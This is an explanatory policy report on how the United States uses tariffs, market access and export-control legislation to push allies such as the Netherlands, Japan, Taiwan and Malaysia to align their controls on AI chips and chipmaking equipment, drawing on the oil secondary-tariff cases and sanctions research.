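# Using tariffs and market access to align other countries' AI export controls

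## The hardware being controlled and the countries whose help is needed

Export controls are laws that require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and to the machines that make those chips. Explaining the aim in December 2023, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and "No way are we going to let them catch up." American firms lead in designing AI chips but rely on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands and Japan. Many of the finished chips go to data centres in still other countries.

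The controls therefore depend on foreign governments. Washington seeks alignment, meaning it wants those governments to adopt and enforce export controls equivalent to its own. It has sometimes relied on persuasion, but it has also used pressure, including tariff threats, threats to cut off access to American buyers or technology, and legal claims over goods that foreign factories make with American tools. The bargaining also includes rewards, such as lower tariffs or a supply of chips.

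### Chips, memory and lithography machines

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. The Californian company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a survey for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chip production above 90 percent.

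High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and delivers data fast enough to keep it busy. The main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. South Korea has roughly half of the world's capacity to make DRAM, the type of working memory used in these stacks.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns by projecting light onto a coated silicon wafer. The shorter the light's wavelength, the finer the lines they can draw. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older type. The best of these, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Factories can still use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same wafer several times. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and are required for the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML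 is the only supplier of EUV machines and the dominant supplier of advanced lithography in general. It depends on two German firms, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. Japan has smaller lithography makers, Nikon and Canon, and a large industry that makes other chip factory equipment, such as machines that etch, clean and inspect wafers. About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024.

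Few industries are as concentrated as the AI supply chain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that many steps in the chain have one to three companies, whereas each sensitive good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This concentration makes control feasible because Washington has only a handful of firms to worry about, but it also gives a great deal of influence to each government that has one of those firms on its territory.

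### American controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring licences for sales to China of AI chips above a set performance. It also required them for equipment and technical help going to Chinese plants that make advanced chips, including logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. BIS generally reviewed chip applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement was close to a ban in practice. Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips that BIS judged nearly comparable for training AI models, and in October 2023 BIS extended the controls to many more chips and machines. In December 2024 it added certain high-bandwidth memory and expanded the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), under which the US claims control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology.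 It also added 140 companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a plan for worldwide licensing of AI chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

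Some recent changes have loosened US controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, changed how the bureau reviews licence applications for certain AI chips. Under one condition in the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The US government approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report from 20 November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps a rule that would extend the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies on hold through 10 January 2027.

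These decisions matter abroad because a government that Washington asks to give up Chinese customers can point to the Chinese customers American firms have kept. Park argued in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) that the administration's reported disagreements over Nvidia's sales to China had already cast doubt on how serious the American effort was.

### Supplier allies and host countries

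Washington needs the help of supplier allies such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan because their companies could sell China what American companies may not, a practice called backfilling. In October 2022, for example, BIS told American companies and citizens that they needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even where the equipment contained nothing American. Dutch and Japanese engineers faced no such rule. The Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed in early 2023 to control some of their own equipment, but Kevin Wolf, a former senior export control official, told a Senate committee that February that their firms would still be able to sell goods and services in China that American competitors could not. Such sales keep a Chinese factory's production line going, while the American supplier loses the contract. Servicing matters as much as sales because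 chipmaking machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance for years after delivery.

Washington is therefore asking supplier allies to restrict the same machines and the same maintenance work. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress at the start of December 2026, would attach a deadline to that request. According to *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable limits on equipment exports and servicing, and the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to the equipment of those that had not. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, identified ASML's immersion DUV machines as a target.

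The European objections are on the public record, although Chinese state media have an obvious interest in quarrels between Washington and its allies. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that four days later the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He added that European controls were effective, with no leakage. Money is also part of the dispute. Park pointed out that export controls cost some allied economies more than others, and recommended that Washington offset the difference.

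In host and transit countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, the risk is diversion, in which controlled goods reach a forbidden user through a third country or a false buyer. These countries do not make rival AI chips, so they have little of their own to sell in place of controlled goods. A Chinese company may also rent computing power in a foreign data centre without any chip entering China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were using data centres in countries like Malaysia and Thailand to train AI models on advanced chips.

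American rules already covered part of this. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters in May that since November 2023 they have needed a licence to send such chips to a firm with a Chinese parent, wherever the firm itself is. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further in two respects, as Morrison Foerster's lawyers explained:

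- Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have their headquarters in the United States.
- Exporters anywhere need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, would reach it.

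Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries. In practice, host countries are therefore being asked to check who owns the companies that buy the chips and who uses the chips once they are running. Singapore's government replied that it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. It said it was reviewing the details with the American authorities, but did not promise to adopt the American rules.

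### What allied laws allow

Even a willing ally may lack the legal means to copy an American control. Allen and Goldston sorted export controls into four kinds. List-based controls cover named goods, such as a type of lithography machine. End-user controls cover named buyers, such as those on the Entity List. End-use controls cover otherwise unrestricted goods if the buyer will use them for a particular purpose. Services controls cover work done by people and firms, such as repairs.

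Most allied export control systems grew out of international agreements against the spread of weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The most relevant to chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members adopt a common list of sensitive goods by consensus. Russia is a member and can block additions, and adding a new item can take up to three years. The founding document also rules out measures against any particular state. An ally that wants to restrict chip equipment quickly therefore has to act under its national law. The table shows what Allen and Goldston found in March 2025.

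| | Lists beyond the international agreements | End-user controls | End-use controls | Services controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No power to impose them on chips; member states may act on public security grounds | None; the EU uses sanctions instead | WMD, military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
| Netherlands | Yes, on chip equipment since 2023 | None | Same as EU | Same as EU |
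| Japan | Yes, on 23 types of chip equipment since 2023, with more proposed in January 2025 | List limited to WMD and certain military concerns | WMD | WMD |
| South Korea | Possible since a change of law in August 2024, but not yet used for advanced chip technology | List based on UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories of wafer-making equipment for China | Own entity list | WMD | None in export control law |

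None of these governments had a real equivalent of the FDPR, and an older dispute shows why that matters. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, where the requirement did not apply. The move was legal and defeated much of the control's purpose.

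The gaps in the law are only part of the explanation. Japan restricted chip equipment in 2023 under a 1949 statute, and the Dutch government relied on an existing provision of EU law. Allen and Goldston concluded that enforcement capacity and willingness to act mattered too. Germany also had the power to impose national controls, but it was reluctant in 2024 when American officials asked it to block shipments of Zeiss components to China.

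The survey found that, as of March 2025, no ally had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip firms like those the United States uses. This changed in June 2025, when Taiwan added 601 entities to its export-control list, including Huawei, which designs AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Taiwanese firms now need a permit to ship controlled items to either company, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025). WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) noted that the additions mainly followed the lists of the UN Security Council and of friendly countries. Taiwan has moved closer to American practice on named buyers, though requiring a permit does not in itself ban sales.

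### Signature, enforcement and supply

Whether pressure on these countries works depends on whether success means that a government signs an agreement, that it adopts and enforces a rule, or that China's supply of the hardware falls. Evidence for one of these results is often presented as if it proved the others.

In March 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments announced export controls on chipmaking equipment, but Japan did not enforce its rules until July and the Netherlands not until September. Chinese factories used the interval to stockpile, and China bought more equipment from the two countries than before. The Financial Times, using Chinese customs data, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Some of the increase may reflect the ordinary growth of China's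 chip industry, which a comparison of two summers cannot separate from stockpiling.

Restricted hardware can also get through when a rule is in force. TSMC officially stopped doing business with Huawei in 2020 to comply with American controls. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. Reporters at The Wire China traced a route through Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered chips from TSMC and passed them on.

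A fall in supply does not prove that an export control caused it. In November 2026, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The US had approved those exports, so a US ban cannot explain why they stopped.

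## Secondary tariffs: how they work, their legal basis and their record

A secondary tariff is an import duty that a government puts on one country's goods because of that country's dealings with a third country. The idea entered American chip policy in July 2025 with the White House's AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan urges allies to follow American export controls and not to backfill, meaning supply what those controls withhold. If allies do backfill, it recommends using the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) and "secondary tariffs" to bring them into line. The plan does not develop the idea further. The four recommended actions that follow cover diplomacy, joint controls and sharing information with allies, and none calls for a department to prepare a tariff.

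As far as the public record to early December 2026 shows, the United States has neither imposed nor formally threatened a secondary tariff over chip controls. The pressure on the Netherlands in November 2026 came from the MATCH Act, which relies on export controls. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reported that the Dutch trade minister called the bill's restrictions "far, far too far" and warned that they could stop ASML from doing business in China at all. The closest test of secondary tariffs is the oil trade, where President Trump has threatened them since March 2025 and imposed one.

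### How a secondary tariff works

Trump's order of 24 March 2025 on Venezuelan oil is the clearest model. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Imposing Tariffs on Countries Importing Venezuelan Oil* (2025), sets up the following procedure:

1. A country becomes liable if it imports Venezuelan oil on or after 2 April 2025. Purchases through intermediaries count if officials can reasonably trace the oil to Venezuela.
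2. The Secretary of Commerce determines whether the country has imported such oil.
3. The Secretary of State decides whether to apply the tariff.
4. The rate is 25 percent on all goods from that country, on top of any other duties.
5. The tariff ends one year after the country's last import of Venezuelan oil, or earlier if the Secretary of Commerce so decides.

Step 3 leaves a lot of room for bargaining. The law firm Steptoe pointed out in *Trump Imposes Novel Secondary Tariffs on Countries Importing Venezuelan Oil* that not every buyer would necessarily face the tariff. A country could therefore keep importing oil and escape the duty, or negotiate over something else.

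American importers pay the duty to US customs, so a 25 percent tariff on a $1,000 shipment of furniture adds $250. The furniture maker may have nothing to do with oil, but it has to cut its price or risk losing the sale, and it complains to its government. A secondary tariff used to enforce chip controls might tax Dutch medicines because a Dutch engineer had serviced a chipmaking machine in Shanghai.

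A secondary sanction targets a particular firm or bank. The US Treasury can add a foreign company to its list of Specially Designated Nationals for dealing with a sanctioned party. According to *Hands tied on tariffs by the Supreme Court* (2026), an opinion article in The National, this freezes the company's American assets, bars Americans from doing business with it, and makes trading in dollars nearly impossible. Tariffs raise revenue and are easier to apply to a whole country, whereas a sanction reaches the company that made the sale. But sanctioning an indispensable company is awkward. Cutting off ASML, for example, would also hurt the American chipmakers that depend on its machines.

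### The threat against buyers of Venezuelan oil

In early 2025 Venezuela produced about 900,000 barrels of oil a day. China took roughly 480,000 of them, the United States 250,000, India 63,000 and Europe 44,000, according to *President Trump Threatens “Secondary Tariffs” on Countries Importing Venezuela Oil* (2025), a note in the American Journal of International Law. American sanctions on the state oil company, in place since 2019, had not stopped a black market that supplied China at a discount. The threat of tariffs on countries importing Venezuelan oil was mainly an attempt to stop that trade.

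The United States had not imposed any tariff under the order when the note went to press for publication in September 2025, so any effect up to then came from the threat alone. That effect would be hard to isolate because, in the same month as the order, the Treasury revoked licences that had let Chevron and several other companies produce or buy Venezuelan oil. Estimates put the resulting loss of output at 150,000 to 350,000 barrels a day. The note also cites a Reuters story from 9 April 2025 headlined "Venezuela's Oil Flows Again, After a Week of Panic", which suggests that the first shock was short. Analysts expected the threat to push Chinese and Indian buyers towards Russian oil, and five months later the United States was charging a tariff on Indian goods because India bought Russian oil.

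Trump signed two more orders of this type in early 2026, one on 29 January against countries that supply oil to Cuba and one on 6 February against countries that buy goods or services from Iran (Mondaq, *Trump Tariff Tracker*, 2026). Both left the rate open. The advisory firm APCO (2026) noted on 20 February that neither tariff had taken effect. India is therefore the only one of these cases in which importers are known to have paid such a tariff.

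### The duty on India over Russian oil

On 6 August 2025 Trump ordered an extra 25 percent duty on Indian goods. The White House (2025) justified it by saying that India was "directly or indirectly importing Russian Federation oil". The duty took effect on 27 August and raised the total to 50 percent, because a general 25 percent tariff had begun three weeks earlier.

India had a strong commercial reason to keep buying Russian oil. Sahai (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Sanctions and Tariffs on India’s Russian Oil Imports*, reports that Russia's share of Indian oil imports grew from about 2.5 percent before the invasion of Ukraine to about 36 percent in the 2024–25 financial year. Discounts had saved Indian refiners roughly $12 a barrel.

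India's imports of Russian crude stayed high for the first three months of the duty. Indian commerce ministry figures in Oneindia's *Russian Crude Still Fuels India Despite US Pressure* show 1.6 to 1.8 million barrels a day from August to November 2025. Kpler, which tracks oil tankers, put November at almost 1.9 million, a record for that month, according to India Seatrade News' *India’s Russian crude imports hit new monthly record in November 2025* (2025). Refiners were stocking up before 21 November, when American sanctions on the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil took effect. Sahai estimated that the two supplied 60 percent of India's purchases.

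The fall in India's Russian oil imports came after that date. The Moscow Times' *India's Russian Oil Imports Set to Fall to Lowest Level Since 2022* (2025) cited a Kpler estimate of about 1.1 million barrels a day for December. Singhal and Pati (2026), in *India Feb Russian crude oil imports up on month*, reported 1.09 million barrels a day for January and 1.16 million for February. The February figure was nearly 22 percent lower than a year earlier.

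Euromaidan Press' *India blinks* (2026) credited Trump's tariffs with the December fall, while The Moscow Times pointed to the sanctions. The sanctions explanation fits the timing better, because the duty had been in force for almost three months without a lasting decline. Some of the fall may also have come from stockpiling in November, since refiners with full tanks need less oil.

Sahai's weekly figures start at 1.56 million barrels a day in early August, drop to 1.13 million in late September and recover to 1.69 million a week later. By 2 November, eleven days after Washington announced the sanctions, they are down to 0.94 million, which conflicts with the ministry's and Kpler's figures for November. One possible reason is that Sahai relied on Bloomberg's reports of Russian oil flows, which may count cargoes when they leave Russia rather than when they arrive in India. In both sets of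 figures, though, the larger fall followed the sanctions. The duty could still have mattered by giving the Indian government a reason to accept the loss of Russian oil as part of a trade deal.

In an order of 6 February 2026, Trump ended the duty in return for India's commitment to stop importing Russian oil (*Modifying Duties To Address Threats to the United States*, Federal Register, 2026). He wrote that India had also said it would buy American energy and had agreed to a ten-year framework for defence cooperation. The duty ended the next day. Its removal was part of a wider deal to lower the total tariff on most Indian goods from 50 to 18 percent, as the accounting firm EY (2026) explained. Trump instructed the Commerce Secretary to monitor whether India resumed its purchases of Russian oil, and left open the possibility of reinstating the duty.

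India kept buying Russian oil, and officials told the Indian press that the country would continue to buy wherever oil was available at a competitive price. After the war in Iran disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, Washington changed its position and issued a 30-day waiver for Russian oil. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described calling Indian officials about more than 100 million barrels of Russian crude waiting at sea to unload in China. IANS's *India's Russian oil imports fall as refiners diversify sourcing* (2026) cites Kpler figures showing that India's imports of Russian oil fell from about 2.8 million barrels a day in July 2026 to 1.65 million in November. The duty on India had ended months earlier, and Kpler attributed the autumn decline to better supplies from the Middle East, smaller Russian discounts and high freight costs.

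### How far the oil cases apply to chips

The gap between India's promise and its imports is the most useful part of this record for chip policy. A supplier ally could likewise respond to a tariff by announcing export controls and then licensing most of the sales. Because of the war, nobody can know whether India would have kept its promise in a calmer oil market. Only one duty was collected, so the oil cases cannot provide a success rate.

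The oil tariffs are a worse guide to what would happen to China's supply. Many countries sell crude oil, so India could replace Russian barrels with Saudi or Iraqi ones, and Russia could look for other customers. But if the Dutch government blocks the sale of an EUV machine, China cannot buy an equivalent from another country, so an ally's compliance would affect China much more than India's affected Russia.

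The costs of complying also differ. The oil tariffs were aimed at buyers, and a refinery that gives up Russian crude can buy oil elsewhere, although it may pay more. A chip tariff would be aimed at a seller's home country. A Dutch or Japanese equipment maker that gives up a Chinese customer loses the revenue, and its government may also face Chinese retaliation.

It would also be harder to establish that a country had broken the rule. Analysts can follow oil tankers, yet the estimates for India still disagree. Spare parts, repair visits and remote access to a data centre leave fewer public traces, so an ally accused of backfilling could dispute the finding more easily than an oil importer can.

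### The Supreme Court ruling and the remaining tariff laws

All four orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which gives the President economic powers in an emergency that originates largely abroad. The Act lets him "regulate" imports but does not specifically authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 20 February 2026, in Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA gives the President no power to impose tariffs.

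The ruling removed the legal basis for every secondary tariff Trump had ordered, so he can no longer restore the Indian duty under the same law. It left his power to impose sanctions mostly intact, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). He can still threaten a foreign company with sanctions over its dealings, but he would now need another statute to impose a tariff on its home country.

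| Law | What the government must establish | Main limits | Could an ally's export-control policy be the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | An unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | No tariffs; sanctions remain available | No |
| Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 | A serious balance-of-payments problem | 15 percent, for 150 days unless Congress extends it | Almost certainly not |
| Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Imports of a product threaten national security | Covers the product investigated and its derivatives | Not directly, but it could be a condition for an exemption |
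| Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 | A foreign policy or practice breaches a trade agreement, or is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens US commerce | Requires an investigation and consultations | Possibly; untested |

After the ruling, Trump imposed a temporary 10 percent tariff under Section 122. *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), a report from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, records that the US Court of International Trade declared the tariff unlawful in May. The tariff was already due to expire on 24 July. Section 122 deals with US balance-of-payments problems, and a Dutch sale of a lithography machine to China does not create one.

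Section 301 is a better fit because it concerns the conduct of foreign governments. The administration has begun to use it broadly. As the temporary tariff ran out, Trump imposed Section 301 duties of 10 or 12.5 percent on 60 economies over forced labour (WTOP News, *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*, 23 July 2026). China and Japan objected, and Australia's trade minister called the increases "completely unjustified" (AP, *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor*, 2026).

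On 25 November the administration proposed further duties on 14 economies, including China, Taiwan and the European Union, over alleged overproduction of factory goods. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) gave a range of 15 to 35 percent and said the duties could cover about three-fifths of US imports. The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) described increases of 15 to 20 percent, so the two figures may measure different things. China and Japan were among the countries that protested, according to ABC News' *China and other US trading partners hit back* (2026). The stated reason for the duties is overproduction, not export controls, but they would apply to Taiwan and the European Union, where TSMC and ASML are based.

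The US Trade Representative, who runs Section 301 investigations, could argue that an ally's backfilling burdens American commerce because the ally lets its companies take sales that American companies have to refuse. The ally could reply that Washington caused the loss by forbidding American companies to sell, and that selling a legal product to China is not unreasonable merely because American law forbids it. No court has had to choose between these arguments. A case would also require an investigation, which makes Section 301 a slower threat than an emergency order.

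The administration may not need to win that argument. It can impose a tariff on some other legal basis, then lower the rate in return for export controls, as in its agreement with Malaysia. Export policy then becomes a term of the agreement even though it was not the legal basis for the tariff.

Section 232 could work in the same way. Its legal test is about goods entering the United States, so a Dutch sale to China falls outside it. But the President could put a tariff on imported chips or chipmaking equipment and exempt countries that adopt American-style controls. A court might then ask what those controls have to do with the imports. Judges have traditionally given presidents some deference under Section 232, but the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) cautions that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision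 may have weakened that deference.

### The January 2026 tariff on AI chips

Trump has already used Section 232 on AI chips, though for a different purpose. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-best AI chip, to China if the US government received 25 percent. On 14 January 2026 he imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS issued a matching rule the next day. It replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review and required a laboratory in the United States to test them before they went to China.

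The tariff works because of the testing requirement. TSMC manufactures the chips in Taiwan, and without the rule they could go straight to China. Now they have to enter the United States first, where the tariff applies to them as imports. Chips for American data centres, research, repairs and consumer products are exempt. Companies can often reclaim the import duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out, as the National Law Review pointed out. A $100 million shipment to China therefore costs an extra $25 million.

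Fritz (2026) argued in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* that ordinary protectionism cannot explain this arrangement, because no American factory makes the H200 or the MI325X. Its economic effect is close to that of an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids. Fritz expected the administration to reuse the method for other goods that it could require to be tested in the United States, such as medicines.

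The legal basis is open to challenge. The Congressional Research Service noted that Section 232 allows the President to adjust imports, whereas this tariff seems designed to collect a fee for permission to export. The law behind the export controls also prohibits fees "in connection with" licence applications, and as of March 2026 no court appeared to have interpreted that ban. Defenders can reply that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use, and that chips made in the United States and sold to China would not be subject to it. The companies most affected seem unlikely to sue, since Nvidia publicly welcomed the arrangement.

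The January tariff puts no direct pressure on allies to change their export controls, because the rate on an H200 stays at 25 percent whether the Netherlands tightens its rules or drops them. Nvidia, AMD or their Chinese customers bear the cost, and in return Washington permits the sale. A secondary tariff over backfilling would instead punish a country for allowing sales to China. The January tariff may also be raising little money from Nvidia, which has stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200.

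A wider chip tariff could affect allies much more. Trump's proclamation directed the US Trade Representative to negotiate with foreign governments over imports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and Trump may consider higher tariffs on more products depending on the results, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. In September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration still planned a broad semiconductor tariff. He described an exemption for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

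## What theory and statistics say about threatening friendly states

The broad semiconductor tariff that Lutnick described in September 2026 would give Washington a new way to threaten its allies. Political scientists and economists have studied such threats for decades, though mostly in disputes over other matters, such as trade barriers, labour rights and nuclear weapons. They disagree about how often threats succeed, but most assume that a government compares what it would lose by giving in with what it would lose by refusing, and considers whether the other side is likely to carry out the threat.

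### An ally's calculation

Suppose an ally earns 6 units a year from selling chipmaking equipment to China. It shares some of Washington's worries about China's military and values the security benefit of stopping at 2, so giving up the sales would leave it 4 worse off. Washington threatens a penalty that would leave the ally 10 worse off, and the ally thinks Washington will carry out the threat with probability *q*. The ally's expected loss from refusing is 10*q*, so it agrees to stop selling if 10*q* is greater than 4, or *q* is greater than 0.4.

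If Washington also offers the ally an inducement worth 1, the ally's loss from agreeing falls to 3 and *q* has to exceed only 0.3. If Washington offers no inducement and Beijing would retaliate with a punishment worth 3, the loss rises to 7 and *q* has to exceed 0.7.

An ally that signs an agreement must still decide whether to enforce it. If *q* is 0.8 and there is no inducement or Chinese retaliation, refusing has an expected cost of 8, so the ally signs. It can then keep selling by granting licences freely and inspecting little. If Washington detects such leaks only 30 percent of the time, the expected penalty for lax enforcement is 0.3 × 0.8 × 10, or 2.4. Proper enforcement would cost the ally 4, so it does best to sign the agreement and not enforce it. Washington could change that by detecting more than half of the leaks. It could also raise the penalty to about 17, but a penalty that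 large would probably hurt American importers too, and the ally might doubt that Washington would impose it.

The threat also has to stop once the ally complies. Suppose the ally expects a 50 percent chance of paying the penalty even if it signs and enforces the controls. Compliance then lowers the risk from 80 to 50 percent, which saves the ally 3 in expected penalties but costs it 4, so it refuses. Allies have some reason to worry about this, because Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its control list in 2025 and still faced the American duties proposed in November 2026.

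### Why allies may concede more than rivals

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) argues that economic threats work better against allies than against rivals, although governments make them more readily against rivals. The book defines economic coercion as a threat or act to disrupt economic exchange unless the target accepts a political demand. The definition expressly includes changes to tariff rates, so it covers secondary tariffs.

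A government that gives in to a threat loses whatever it concedes. It may also weaken its position in the next dispute, because the other side has gained something it can use and has learned that pressure works. Both effects matter a lot to a government that expects many more conflicts with the country threatening it. An ally expects fewer, so it can focus on its immediate losses. In the example, a government that gives in to a rival might lose an extra 3 in future disputes, so *q* would have to exceed 0.7 instead of 0.4.

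The same expectation affects the country making the threat, which this literature calls the sender. A sender will accept considerable losses of its own to hurt a rival. It has less to gain from a long dispute with an ally, so it makes a threat only when the ally would lose much more than it would. Drezner's predictions combine the two effects:

| | Allies (few future conflicts expected) | Rivals (many future conflicts expected) |
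|---|---|---|
| Target would lose much more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target would lose only a little more | No threat | Minor concessions |

Drezner opened the book with two cases. United Nations sanctions from August 1990 cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national product, yet Iraq did not give up any of Kuwait until a military coalition drove it out. In 1991 the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the June 1992 election, and his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to the American terms that August. The Israeli case supports the theory, but the concession took about a year and a change of government. Washington was also withholding a favour, which is easier to justify to an ally than a new penalty.

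The Netherlands is hard to place in the table, because a tariff on Dutch goods or a ban on dealings with ASML would also hurt American companies. If the gap in costs is small, Drezner's theory predicts that Washington will make no threat. As of early December 2026, Washington had made no formal threat of a secondary tariff over chips, which would fit that prediction, although the legal obstacles could also explain it.

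The theory also suggests that repeated threats could weaken the advantage over allies, who concede because they expect few future conflicts. A government that receives a new tariff threat every few months has reason to expect more, and may begin to bargain as a rival would. Drezner's 1999 book takes a country's expectations as given, so it offers little guidance on how quickly they change.

### Why successful threats are hard to count

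The best-known collection of sanctions cases suggests that economic pressure usually fails. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott surveyed cases up to 1990 and counted 34 percent as successes, or 24 percent for sanctions imposed after 1973. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the same data and accepted only 5 percent as successes. Much of this gap comes from disagreement about what caused the outcomes. Pape attributed several of the supposed successes to military force or the threat of it. That dispute matters less for chip controls, because nobody expects Washington to threaten the Netherlands with military force.

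*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) identified a different problem: only five of the 116 cases in the collection ended with a threat, and in the others the sender imposed sanctions. Yet a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede as soon as it believes the threat, and a sender that would rather back down than carry out its threat has little reason to make one. If both sides knew each other's intentions and could divide the disputed issue in any proportion, every threat would succeed and no sender would impose sanctions.

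In practice, senders do impose sanctions, and Drezner listed three explanations from bargaining theory. The two sides may misjudge each other's resolve, they may not trust each other to keep a bargain, or the issue may be impossible to split. All three make a dispute harder to settle, so a sample of imposed sanctions consists mostly of difficult cases and leaves out the easy successes.

Drezner looked for some of the missing cases in disputes where American law requires the threat to be made formally and publicly. Other researchers had already collected 195 of these disputes, which concerned foreign trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules.

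| Subject of the dispute | Success when Washington only threatened | Success when Washington imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers, under Section 301 | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All cases | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The difference across all 195 cases was statistically significant. Among the trade-barrier cases alone, it narrowly missed significance even at the lenient 10 percent level. These cases are the most relevant because Section 301 is the surviving law that comes closest to allowing a secondary tariff.

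The coding is useful for judging alignment because it takes enforcement into account. If a government changed its law but did not enforce it, the researchers recorded only a "nominal" concession, which Drezner did not count as a success. By that standard, the case in the worked example where the ally signs but does not enforce the controls would count as a failure.

The success rate for both groups together, 59 percent overall and 52 percent for trade barriers, is a better guide to whether a new threat will work than the 67 percent figure. When Washington makes a threat, it does not know whether the target will give in or whether it will have to impose the penalty. Even the combined rates may be too high because, as Drezner acknowledged, a sender may decide against a threat it expects to fail, and such cases never enter the data. Some governments also change their policies before anyone threatens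 them, which biases the rates in the other direction.

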